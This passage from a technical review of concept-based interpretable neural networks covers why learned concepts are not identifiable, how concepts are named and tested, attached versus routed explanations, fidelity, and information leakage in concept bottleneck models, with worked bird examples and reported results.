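Neither reconstruction nor contrast determines what each individual concept means. To see why, suppose a network describes each bird by two values, s for how striped its chest is and b for how long its beak is. Across birds, these values follow independent bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with an average of zero and the same spread. The task score is 2s − b.

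Plot every bird as a point, with s on one axis and b on the other, then turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new values are:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2

A second network could use u and v as its concepts. Its decoder can compute s = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2 and then continue as before, so it redraws every bird equally well. Its task predictor can use the score (u − 3v)/√2, which equals 2s − b.

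For a bird with s = 2 and b = 1, the two networks give these explanations:

| | First concept | Second concept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | stripes: 2 × 2 = 4 | beak: −1 × 1 = −1 | 3 |
| Rotated axes | u: 0.71 × 2.12 = 1.5 | v: −2.12 × −0.71 = 1.5 | 3 |

In the original network, the stripes count strongly in favour and the beak counts slightly against. In the rotated network, two concepts, u and v, count equally in favour, and neither has a simple name. A high u means "striped and long-beaked", and a high v means "plain and long-beaked".

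Intervening on s also has a different effect from intervening on u. Setting s to 0 removes the stripes without changing the beak, which lowers the score to −1. Setting u to 0 lowers the score to 1.5, and the result describes a bird with fewer stripes and a shorter beak.

The losses do not distinguish the two networks. The task and reconstruction losses are identical, and the stability penalty is zero in both because their relevances are constant. Contrastive losses usually compare two lists of concept values by their dot product or the angle between them, and applying the same rotation to every list changes neither. The rotated values also follow independent bell curves with the same spread, so their statistics match those of the original values. A penalty on the average size of the concept values would also be the same for both networks.

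### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a much more general version of this result. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor of the data, such as the stripes, changes only one number in it. The theorem assumes that there are two or more factors, that they vary continuously and independently, and that the learner sees only the images. It does not restrict how the factors produce the images.

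Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many ways to recombine the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, yet the new factors have the same distribution as the old. A model built on the new factors can generate the same images with the same frequencies as one built on the old factors. A method trained only on images cannot distinguish the two models, so any representation it learns is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

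The proof extends the rotation to factors that don't follow bell curves. It replaces each factor with its percentile, converts each percentile into the matching value from a bell curve, rotates those values, and then reverses the first two steps. The combined transformation is usually nonlinear, but a deep network can represent it.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images with known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how disentangled the models' representations were. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used in training. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the factors.

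The theorem applies to learning from images alone, whereas the networks in this section also learn from task labels. In the bird example, the task labels made no difference because the task predictor could compensate for the rotation. Task labels can help only if something prevents the predictor from compensating. Locatello and colleagues also stress that unsupervised learning may work in practice if the method's built-in assumptions match the structure of the data.

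### Assumptions that fix the axes

One response is to give the network a little more information than single images. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), also by Locatello and others, uses pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, such as two nearby frames of a video. It proves that such pairs can be enough to identify the factors. If two photographs show the same bird before and after it moults, and only the stripes have changed, then s changes and b does not, but both u and v change. Training the network to explain each pair with as few changes as possible therefore favours the original axes. Nobody has to label which factor changed. However, according to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), the method requires the number of factors that changed in each pair, although the original paper describes its setting as one where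 this number is unknown.

Sparsity also helps if only a few concepts apply to each image. Suppose most birds are unusual in either their stripes or their beak, but not both. A bird with s = 2 and b = 0 has one non-zero value on the original axes and two on the rotated ones, 1.41 and −1.41, so a penalty on non-zero values favours the original axes.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives exact conditions for recovering concepts without labels. Suppose each example involves at most s concepts, where s is now a whole number, and the network's features are a weighted sum of one fixed direction per concept. If no direction in any set of 2s directions is a weighted sum of the others, the data determine the concepts except for their order and scale. The paper also restates a classic result for independent concepts, which need not be sparse.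 If the features are a weighted sum and at most one concept follows a bell curve, the data determine the concepts except for their order. This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows curved transformations that a weighted sum rules out.

Most networks encourage sparsity only through a penalty, so they may not meet these conditions. Squires and Ravikumar point to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to extract concepts from networks after training. Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting values can produce very different concepts.

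The network's architecture can also rule out some alternatives. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, mention earlier proofs that assume each pixel depends on only one object, or that an image is the sum of separate contributions from its parts. Real photographs often violate the first assumption, for example when a branch hides part of a bird.

BotCL's quantisation loss also discourages rotation. If 1 means "present" and −1 means "absent", a striped, long-beaked bird has the values (1, 1), which a 45-degree rotation changes to (1.41, 0). The loss penalises such values. But it would not penalise a network for replacing "long beak" with "either striped or long-beaked, but not both", which is also a yes-or-no property and, together with "striped", preserves all the information.

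### Names from the top examples

Even if a network perfectly separates stripes from beak length, someone still has to name the two variables. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola illustrate each concept with the few training examples that have the highest values for it, and most later work does the same.

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang interpret one concept as "rounded faces" because its top images included alarm clocks and rotary telephones, and another as "flat screens" because its top images included televisions and monitors. They describe a third as capturing "samples with wings", but its images showed some oddly shaped cars as well as aeroplanes, which suggests that the name is not quite right.

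Top examples can mislead because they show only one end of the scale. The birds with the highest u in the rotated network would have very striped chests and very long beaks, and a viewer might easily conclude that u means "striped chest". A bird with equally strong stripes but a very short beak would have a u near zero, so it would not appear among the examples. The viewer would have to look for such birds to find the mistake.

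Wang and colleagues tested how well people can name BotCL's concepts. For each bird concept, 30 participants looked at test images with the relevant regions highlighted and chose phrases from a list, or "none of them" if they found nothing consistent. They chose a phrase 87% of the time, compared with 95% for concepts the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Two participants gave exactly the same answer 53% of the time for BotCL's concepts and 60% for the hand-marked ones. The gap was wider for digits, 58% against 84%. People can usually see something in these concepts, but they often disagree about what it is. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) also reports that people have trouble understanding unlabelled concepts in text.

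Researchers can check the name they give a learned concept by changing the concept's value and seeing what happens. Wang and colleagues switched off a concept that seemed to mark the vertical stroke of a 9, and the decoder drew something like a 0. For birds, they searched for the photographs with the most similar concept values, and switching off the concept for a yellow head brought up more black-headed birds. Such tests are stronger evidence than a concept's top examples because they show how the concept affects the result.

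Naming of this kind is post hoc, because training produces only the variable, and a person who studies the finished network adds the description that Madsen and colleagues also require. This is still an improvement on a fully post hoc explanation, because the network certainly uses the variable in its prediction. But part of Rudin's complaint about having two things to troubleshoot applies here too. If an explanation cites "striped chest" for a plain bird, either the network has made a mistake or the name is wrong.

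Xiang and colleagues avoid this step by learning concepts that are already phrases. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, proposes several descriptions of each unlabelled image. A second vision-language model scores how much better each description fits that image than it fits other images, and training makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. A simple classifier using the resulting phrases identified CUB species with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 74.8% using phrases the same model produced before this training. The contrastive score selects useful phrases, but the words and their connection to images come from the two pretrained models.

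### How the first two premises hold up

Premise 1 was that task labels alone do not give a network's concepts a meaning people can recognise. BotCL is evidence against a strict reading of this premise. Its contrastive version used only class labels, both in its own training and in the pretraining of its image network, yet participants could describe most of its bird concepts. Besides these labels, it used attention maps and rules about how concepts should behave, neither of which required concept labels.

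Zheng and colleagues prove that class labels can identify hidden concepts without concept labels if the classes differ in enough ways. For example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but only sharks are predators and only turtles have shells. Comparing the two classes separates what they share from what is unique to each, and comparing more classes can separate the rest. With enough variety among the classes, the class-related concepts are uniquely determined except for their order and the scale on which the model measures them.

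However, the proof relies on demanding conditions. The concepts must be independent of each other within each class, which fails for a bird species whose males have both a bright crown and a bright throat while the females have neither. The model must also reproduce the whole range of images in each class and use as few links between classes and concepts as possible. The proof does not cover an ordinary classifier, which only has to tell the classes apart. Task labels therefore sometimes produce recognisable concepts but do not guarantee them, so Premise 1 holds only in a weaker form.

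Sparsity, architecture and variety among the classes can all narrow down what a variable represents, but premise 2, that meaning must come from annotation or self-supervision, leaves them out. The premise also treats annotation and self-supervision as equivalent, even though annotation supplies a name and trains the variable to match it, while self-supervision through reconstruction or contrast shapes the variable without naming it.

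People or another model must still name the learned concepts, but this takes far less work than labelling every image. BotCL used 50 concepts for the bird photographs, so someone would have to name and check only those 50.

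## One network trained with concept labels, with self-supervision and with neither

Concept labels and self-supervision are hard to compare across the networks described so far because those networks also differ in design. Sarkar and colleagues trained a single design in three ways: with concept labels, with rotation prediction as self-supervision, and with neither. In their design, another part of the network computes the answer. The concepts accompany that answer but do not produce it, which affects how to interpret the results.

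### The parts of the network and their losses

The design starts from an ordinary image classifier, called the backbone. Its encoder computes the internal representation z, and its classifier turns z into a class. The main experiments use ResNet-18, a small standard image network. Sarkar and colleagues add three parts:

- The concept encoder is a single layer that computes one number per concept from z.
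- The decoder tries to redraw the photograph from the concept values.
- The concept classifier is a single layer that predicts the class from the concept values alone.

All the parts train together to lower this loss:

classification loss + α × reconstruction loss + β × fidelity loss

The classification loss compares the backbone's prediction with the correct class. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the photograph and the decoder's copy. The fidelity loss compares the concept classifier's prediction with the backbone's, so the concept classifier learns to imitate the backbone, including its mistakes.

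Two further losses are optional. If the dataset has concept labels, one loss penalises concept values that differ from them. For self-supervision by rotation, a small extra classifier predicts the rotation angle from the concept values, and the second loss is the cross-entropy of that prediction. The paper's *Supplementary* lists loss weights of 0.0001 for reconstruction, 0.1 for fidelity, 1 for concept labels and 0.1 for rotation.

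Even the version with neither option has some self-supervision, because it keeps the reconstruction loss. When Sarkar and colleagues removed the decoder on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, accuracy rose slightly, but the images that most strongly activated each concept no longer had anything obvious in common. This agrees with the weaker form of premise 1, that task labels do not guarantee recognisable concepts, although the researchers judged the images only by eye.

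The decoder and the rotation classifier aren't needed after training. Only the backbone and the small module that produces the explanation remain, so the network runs about as fast as a concept bottleneck model. One training pass through CIFAR-10 took 6.9 seconds, compared with 4.2 for a concept bottleneck model and 11.3 for the original self-explaining neural network.

### What the three kinds of training achieved

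The table uses two measures besides task accuracy. Concept-only accuracy is the share of test images for which the concept classifier predicts the correct class. Fidelity is the share for which the concept classifier and the backbone predict the same class, whether or not it is correct. Sarkar and colleagues did not report fidelity for the versions with rotation.

| Dataset and number of concepts | Extra training signal | Task accuracy | Concept-only accuracy | Fidelity |
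|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | None | 91.68% | 90.86% | 99.11% |
| | Rotation | 91.28% | 90.93% | – |
| ImageNet (100) | None | 65.09% | 59.73% or 58.73% | 90.22% |
| | Rotation | 64.84% | 60.28% | – |
| AwA2 (85) | None | 81.04% | 79.29% | 97.84% |
| | Rotation | 79.89% | 79.77% | – |
| | Concept labels | 85.70% | 83.30% | 97.19% |
| CUB (312) | None | 63.05% | 61.49% | 97.52% |
| | Rotation | 61.93% | 61.81% | – |
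| | Concept labels | 65.28% | 62.59% | 95.87% |

These accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. Xiang and colleagues, for example, reached 85.1% on CUB in 2026 using pretrained vision-language models. Sarkar and colleagues list only 6,033 photographs for CUB, about half as many as in the version Koh and colleagues used, so the two papers' bird results are not comparable.

In the table, concept labels helped most. They raised task accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on AwA2 and 2.2 on CUB, and concept-only accuracy by 4.0 and 1.1. Fidelity fell slightly on both datasets. A likely reason is that the labels train the concept values to match properties that people chose, whether or not the backbone uses them.

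Sarkar and colleagues did not report results for a plain ResNet-18, so the table cannot show whether the added parts reduced accuracy. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc made that comparison in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) for FLINT, a similar design that also trains a concept-based interpreter alongside an ordinary classifier. On four image datasets, the classifier's accuracy was within 0.4 points of that of the same network trained alone.

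### Why predicting rotations helped so little

*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) proposed the rotation task for training image networks without labels. The task is meant to work because a network must recognise some of an image's content, such as a bird's head and feet, to tell which way up it is. Earlier work used such tasks to improve a network's general representation, but Sarkar and colleagues applied this one to the concept values, hoping to improve the concepts themselves.

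The gains in concept-only accuracy were small, at 0.07 points on CIFAR-10, 0.32 on CUB and 0.48 on AwA2. The CIFAR-10 gain amounts to seven of the 10,000 test images. Sarkar and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. On AwA2, concept labels improved the same measure about eight times as much.

The gain on ImageNet is either 0.55 or 1.55 points, because the paper gives concept-only accuracy without rotation as 59.73% in one place and 58.73% in another. The smaller gain is more likely because the *Supplementary* repeats the 59.73% figure.

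Rotation prediction also lowered task accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.25 to 1.15 points. On AwA2 and CUB, the gap between task accuracy and concept-only accuracy shrank to 0.12 points, but mainly because the backbone became less accurate.

One possible explanation comes from *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations* (Misra and van der Maaten, 2019), which points out that a network trained to predict how an image was altered has to keep information about the alteration. That information is of little use for recognising what the image shows. For example, a concept value that helps to predict the angle of a photograph must change as the photograph turns, even though a striped chest in it stays striped.

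Misra and van der Maaten tested this idea with a jigsaw task, cutting images into nine pieces and shuffling them. They trained a network to give an image and its shuffled version similar representations, and compared it with an earlier network trained to predict the arrangement of the pieces. A linear classifier correctly identified 45.7% of ImageNet images using the earlier network's representations and 63.6% using the new network's. The figure for a network trained to predict image rotation was 48.9%. The contrastive loss in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* also rewards similarity between altered copies of an image.

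Concept-only accuracy measures how well the concept values predict the class. A value can do that without corresponding to anything a person could name, so even a large gain would not have shown that rotation made the concepts easier to recognise.

### Routed and attached explanations

In a concept bottleneck model, the task predictor receives only the concepts. The design by Sarkar and colleagues instead produces the explanation alongside the prediction. The backbone's classifier and the concept encoder both take z as input, but the classifier never receives the concept values. The task accuracies in the table are therefore those of the backbone alone, as Sarkar and colleagues state.

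The difference matters when someone corrects a concept. In the earlier sparrow example, changing "striped chest" from 0.1 to 1 changed the prediction from "Le Conte's sparrow" to "Savannah sparrow". In an attached design, the same correction could change the concept classifier's answer but not the backbone's, so if the backbone had wrongly predicted "Le Conte's sparrow", the network would still return it.

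Koh and colleagues trained a multi-task network, which predicts concepts and the task side by side. It had the lowest error on CUB, 16.2%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network, but no one could correct its answers by changing the predicted concepts. Its low error suggests that concept labels can improve the layers shared by both outputs even when the answer does not depend on the concept values. This may be why the labels raised the backbone's accuracy in Sarkar and colleagues' experiments.

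Some designs lie between the two. A side-channel model predicts from its concept values together with other information from the image that has no human-readable meaning. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much such models depend on the extra information by replacing it with one fixed value for every image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were enough to determine the right answer.

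Debot and Marra then added a penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is disabled. In one test, a model with a linear task predictor judged whether a face looked young. The penalty lowered its accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and most of the weight moved from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. The penalty also made predictions respond more to corrected concepts.

| Design | What produces the answer | Effect of correcting a concept |
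|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | The concept values alone | Can change the answer |
| Self-explaining neural network | The concept values, weighted by relevances computed from the image | Can change the answer, but the relevances stay the same |
| Side-channel model | The concept values and other information from the image | Can change the answer, but less so if the model relies on the side channel |
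| Attached design | The backbone | None |

An attached explanation resembles a post hoc one in some ways, even though it forms during training. Sarkar and colleagues wanted to make faults easier to trace, but if the concepts indicate a cat and the backbone predicts a dog, either part could be wrong. Parekh and colleagues also fitted their interpreter to already trained classifiers, and report that the explanations were still meaningful and agreed closely with the classifiers.

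### What fidelity measures

In a routed design, the concepts produce the prediction, so fidelity is 100% by definition. Fidelity has to be measured in an attached design. On ImageNet it was 90.22%, so for about one image in ten the concepts pointed to a different class from the network's prediction.

An attached design partly answers Rudin's objection that users cannot tell when an imitation is wrong, because anyone who keeps the concept classifier can compare its answer with the backbone's for every image. Parekh and colleagues suggest treating a disagreement as a reason to doubt the prediction. They studied disagreements on a dataset of simple drawings, where fidelity was 90.8%. The backbone was right while the concept classifier left the correct class out of its top three in only 0.7% of cases. Three of these drawings were labelled as apples, but none of the three looked like an apple.

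But the two answers can agree for different reasons. The backbone might recognise a bird from the branch it sits on, while the concept classifier recognises it from its striped chest. If the branch and the striped chest usually occur together, fidelity will be high, but the explanation will not show that the network depends on the branch. Sharing z makes this less likely than it would be with a completely separate imitation. Still, Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot guarantee complete faithfulness, because the classifier and the interpreter differ in their final layers.

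Fidelity also tends to fall on harder tasks. In *Advancing Ante Hoc Explainable Models through Generative Adversarial Networks*, Garg, Vemuri and Balasubramanian (2024) reran the method of Sarkar and colleagues on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The backbone was 64.46% accurate, but concept-only accuracy was 44.65%. Because these accuracies differ by 19.8 points, the two classifiers must disagree on at least 19.8% of the images, so fidelity was at most 80.2%. Garg and colleagues also replaced the decoder with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. In their main comparison, this raised concept-only accuracy to at most 45.36%. FLINT's fidelity was 85.2% on CIFAR-100 and 80.0% on CUB.

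### Concepts that copy the classes

Fidelity can also be high when the concepts explain very little. Suppose a network has ten classes and ten concepts. The concept encoder could set each concept value to the backbone's score for one class, such as "cat" or "dog", and the concept classifier could output these scores unchanged. Fidelity and concept-only accuracy would then be as high as possible, but the explanation for "cat" would only be that the image had a high score for "cat".

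Parekh and colleagues warn about this problem and discourage it with losses that favour having only a few concepts active for each image but many across the dataset. They found that the problem arose when the interpreter used the output of the last block of convolutional layers in a ResNet. Only one concept was active for each image, and each concept responded to a single class, so they used slightly earlier layers. Giving too much weight to the fidelity loss had a similar effect.

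The concept encoder of Sarkar and colleagues takes the encoder's final output as its input. On CIFAR-10, each of its concepts corresponded to features of a single class, which the researchers attribute to how little the classes have in common. But Parekh and colleagues found a concept on the same dataset that responded mainly to wheels and was relevant to both cars and trucks. When Sarkar and colleagues raised the number of concepts from 10 to 15 (*Supplementary*), a concept for deer appeared, but horses, trucks and cars now had two concepts each. Task accuracy was between 91.5% and 91.7% with 5, 10 or 15 concepts, which is not surprising when the backbone produces the answer.

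Sarkar and colleagues used 100 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the concepts could not include a separate copy of every class score. ImageNet is the only one of the four datasets with fewer concepts than classes, and it has by far the lowest fidelity in the table. Its concepts look more like real explanations, since one responded to the faces of cheetahs and other cats, and another to several kinds of wolf and dog. Some unlabelled concepts on the other datasets were not copies of classes either, such as one on AwA2 that resembled "long neck" and one on CUB that resembled "red wing".

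A small user study is inconclusive. Ten people looked at the top images for five CIFAR-10 concepts and chose the closest description from a list. They agreed on 90% to 100% of the images, but the list included class names as well as properties such as "pointy" and "grey", so a concept that merely detected cats would have been easy to name. On ImageNet, agreement ranged from 50% to 100%.

### Interventions and distance to the true attributes

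In the first of two further tests, Sarkar and colleagues scaled the concept values to between 0 and 1, set every value above a threshold to 0, and recomputed the class from the concepts. If accuracy falls sharply, they conclude that the concepts faithfully explain the network's decisions. On AwA2, accuracy fell from 79.29% to 37.61% for their network trained without concept labels, from 81.61% to 40.29% for the concept bottleneck model, and from 76.41% to 61.39% for the self-explaining neural network.

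The result for their own network applies only to the concept classifier. The backbone would still be 81.04% accurate after the change, because it does not use the concept values. Concepts that copied the class scores would also pass the test, since setting the highest score to 0 removes the answer.

The test is more informative about the self-explaining neural network, whose predictions do use its concepts. It kept much of its accuracy without its most active concepts, which suggests that its relevances carry much of the information about the class. Similarly, when Parekh and colleagues shuffled the concept values within each image, the self-explaining network lost only 0.3 to 17.5 points of accuracy on four datasets, while FLINT's interpreter lost more than 74 points on each.

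The second test measures the distance between the learned concept values and the true attributes in the dataset. This makes sense with concept labels, because training ties each value to a particular attribute. Without labels, the order of the concepts is arbitrary. If an image has stripes but no long beak, its true attributes are (1, 0). A network that has learned both concepts perfectly but in the opposite order returns (0, 1), which is a distance of √2, or about 1.41, from the true attributes.

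A fair comparison would first match each learned concept to the attribute it most resembles and put the values on the same scale. Sarkar and colleagues do not describe such matching. They report a distance of 0.97 on AwA2 for their network without labels and 0.99 for the self-explaining neural network, and conclude that their network's concepts are closer to the true attributes. Without matching, such a small difference is not good evidence for that conclusion. With labels, their network's distance was 0.89, slightly better than the concept bottleneck model's 0.91.

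They also compared their concepts with two post hoc methods, LIME and Grad-CAM, which identify important parts of an image. They altered each image according to the LIME or Grad-CAM explanation and passed it through the network again. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 34.23% with LIME, 76.91% with Grad-CAM and 90.86% with the concepts alone. This comparison gives the concepts an advantage, because the concept classifier had trained on concept values, while the altered images may have looked unlike anything in the network's training data.

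### Why Sarkar and colleagues separated the two

Sarkar and colleagues give two reasons for separating the explanation from the prediction: it preserves most of the network's accuracy, and it lets the same design work with or without concept labels. The table supports the first reason. On CUB with labels, the backbone was 65.28% accurate, compared with 64.17% for the concept bottleneck model they trained for comparison. The concepts alone gave 62.59%, so they were less useful for identifying birds than the bottleneck model's concepts. On AwA2, the concepts alone did better than the bottleneck model, 83.30% against 81.61%.

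*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends this approach more generally, measuring an explanation by how well a predictor built from it performs. An opaque model scored 0.917 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an interpretable model trained directly on the task scored 0.900. Predictors built from explanations of the opaque model performed nearly as well as the model itself. The paper therefore concludes that using an opaque model with explanations keeps its accuracy and loses little of what an interpretable model would show. But it notes that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could perform well for the wrong reasons.

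By the same measure, the gap between task accuracy and concept-only accuracy shows roughly how much accuracy would be lost if the concepts produced the answer. Without concept labels, the gap was 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, under two points on AwA2 and CUB, and five or six points on ImageNet. In the rerun on CIFAR-100, it was almost 20 points. Separating the answer from the concepts therefore preserves the most accuracy where the concepts account for the fewest of the network's answers, and there is less reason to do it where the gap is small. Parekh and colleagues note that anyone who puts faithfulness first can use the interpreter as the final network, so that its concepts determine the answer.

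## What a learned concept really encodes

Even when concepts are annotated, the labels only loosely constrain the network's concept values. Concept accuracy, the usual check, counts a value as correct if it falls on the right side of 0.5, but the task predictor receives the exact number. Any information the concept encoder puts into that number beyond what the concept's name describes is called leakage, and it can affect the predictor's answer.

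### Two sparrows with the same concept label

Savannah sparrows and song sparrows both have striped chests. Suppose a model has to tell them apart using only the concept "striped chest", in a set of photographs split evenly between the two species. The concept label is 1 for every photograph, so a task predictor given the labels could only guess and would be right half the time.

Now suppose the concept encoder returns 0.9 for every Savannah sparrow and 0.7 for every song sparrow, and the task predictor computes:

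score = 10 × (striped chest) − 8

The score is 1 for a Savannah sparrow and −1 for a song sparrow. If a positive score means "Savannah sparrow", the model is always right. Its concept accuracy is also 100%, since 0.9 and 0.7 both count as "striped". But its explanation is a striped chest, which both birds have, so that cannot be what separates them.

Joint training rewards this. With cross-entropy losses and λ = 1, the average concept loss is 0.23 and the task loss is 0.31, for a total of 0.54. An encoder that returned 0.9 for both species would lower the concept loss to 0.11, but the task loss would be 0.69 and the total 0.80. Raising λ increases the penalty for the difference between the two values, but the network can shrink the difference and use larger weights. Values of 0.90 and 0.89 give the same task loss if the score is 200 × (striped chest) − 179.

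Correcting a concept can then make the prediction wrong. A birdwatcher who sees the stripes on a song sparrow might change the 0.7 to 1. This raises the score from −1 to 2, and the model switches from the right species to the wrong one, to which it now assigns a probability of 88%.

### Leakage in trained networks

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the knee X-ray task of Koh and colleagues. They trained bottleneck models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value. That predictor had an error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so the single learned value must have carried much more information than its label. Independently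 trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as the predictor given true values.

In sequential training, the concept encoder is trained without the task labels, so its training doesn't reward leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports leakage there too. The researchers took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both labels were 0 for every image. A second network then used the encoder's two outputs to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% possible from the concept labels alone.

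The reason is that a concept value reflects how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance varies from digit to digit. In these images, the "4" values roughly followed the main direction in which the digits differ. That direction alone is enough to separate odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. They generated data from three independent numbers, and the task was to predict whether at least two of them were positive. A joint model with labels for only the first two concepts, "x is positive" and "y is positive", ranked 99.9% of pairs of positive and negative cases correctly. A network that received the true labels for those two concepts ranked 87.5% correctly. The joint model had encoded information about the third number in its values for the other two concepts, and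 each of those values predicted the third number well above chance.

Concept whitening, which makes the concept axes uncorrelated, did not prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict every concept from every axis they tested, because uncorrelated values can depend on each other nonlinearly. The method also computes each axis value by summarizing a larger pattern of activity, but the rest of the network uses the whole pattern.

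Another test is to shuffle the concept labels before training, so that they carry no information about the task. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. When Park did this on two sets of small photographs, the accuracy of a model with yes/no concept values was at or near chance, but Label-Free CBM, which gets its concepts from other AI models, was almost as accurate as it was without shuffling.

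In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point to a structural cause in that design. Its concept layer multiplies the image features f by a matrix W₁, and its task predictor multiplies the result by a matrix W₂. Together, these steps are the same as multiplying f by the single matrix W = W₂W₁, so with enough concepts the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier of the features, whatever the concepts are. Such models reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes when their "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step before the concept values so that the two matrices can't be combined into one.

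### Concepts that respond to the wrong part of the image

A model can predict a concept correctly from the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened in both jointly and independently trained models. However, saliency maps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models.

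Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, test the same thing by changing the image. If a concept such as "red fruit" depends only on certain pixels, then covering those pixels should change its value, and covering the pixels for an unrelated concept should not. They also search for the change outside the relevant region that alters the value most, and they compare real images that share the concept but differ elsewhere. Many of the models failed these tests, even on datasets with no misleading shortcut to learn. Sinha and Zhang, citing this work, report that models still predicted a concept when a mask completely covered the part of the image that shows it.

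Raman and colleagues distinguish this problem from leakage. Suppose an encoder infers a striped chest from the shape of the bird's head, much as the models of Saralajew and colleagues did after training on species-level labels. It might return exactly 1 for every striped species and 0 for every other, so its output would contain no information beyond the concept label. But it would be wrong about a bird with an unusual chest, and the explanation would name a feature the network had not used. Independent training reduces leakage but doesn't solve this problem, because the encoder can still fit the concept labels by using the shortcut.

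### Two scores for leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage by comparing the learned concept values with the labels. It uses mutual information, I(a; b), the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The total uncertainty about b is its entropy, H(b).

The concepts-task score asks how much more a learned value ĉ reveals about the class y than the true label c does:

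concepts-task leakage = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y), or 0 if this is negative

The sparrow example has two equally common species, so H(y) is one bit. The concept label is always 1, so it gives no information about which species a bird is, but the learned value identifies the species. The score is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

The interconcept score compares pairs of concepts:

interconcept leakage = I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂)/√(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁; c₂)/√(H(c₁)H(c₂)), or 0 if this is negative

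Black crowns and black throats often occur together, so their learned values should be somewhat connected. The score is positive only if the learned values are more closely connected than the labels are.

Parisini and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how a model responds to corrections. They measured how far the bottleneck model's accuracy, with every concept set to its true value, fell below that of a separate predictor trained on the true values. A larger gap means the model relied more on information that corrections remove. Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with this gap at 0.49 to 0.84 (statistically significant on all eight), and the interconcept score at 0.41 to 0.86 (significant on five).

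Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal the problem. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that differed only in λ, the weight of the concept loss. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 still classified every example correctly, but the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33%.

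Their experiments identify four causes of leakage:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage falls as λ rises, but it levels off above zero, and a very large λ can make training fail.
- **Values with too much room.** A yes/no label needs only two values. Probabilities can hold more than that, and unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts from the training labels increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
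- **A task predictor that is too simple.** A linear predictor cannot compute a rule such as "striped chest or white throat, but not both", so the encoder may build part of the rule into the concept values. This increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

The last cause is awkward, because designers often choose a linear task predictor to make the explanation easy to follow.

### Yes/no values

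The obvious remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before the task predictor receives it. In the sparrow example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, and accuracy drops to 50%, the most that the concept can support. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy with graded values and about 50% with rounded values on artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the classes.

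Rounding reduces accuracy on real tasks too. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared jointly trained models on CUB. The model with graded values identified the species correctly 70.8% of the time, against 65.0% for the one with yes/no values. Independent training also prevents the two parts from adapting to each other, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out. Havasi and colleagues recover some accuracy by predicting the yes/no concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. Such a model reached 76.1% in the comparison by Galliamov and colleagues, though predicting concepts in sequence is slow.

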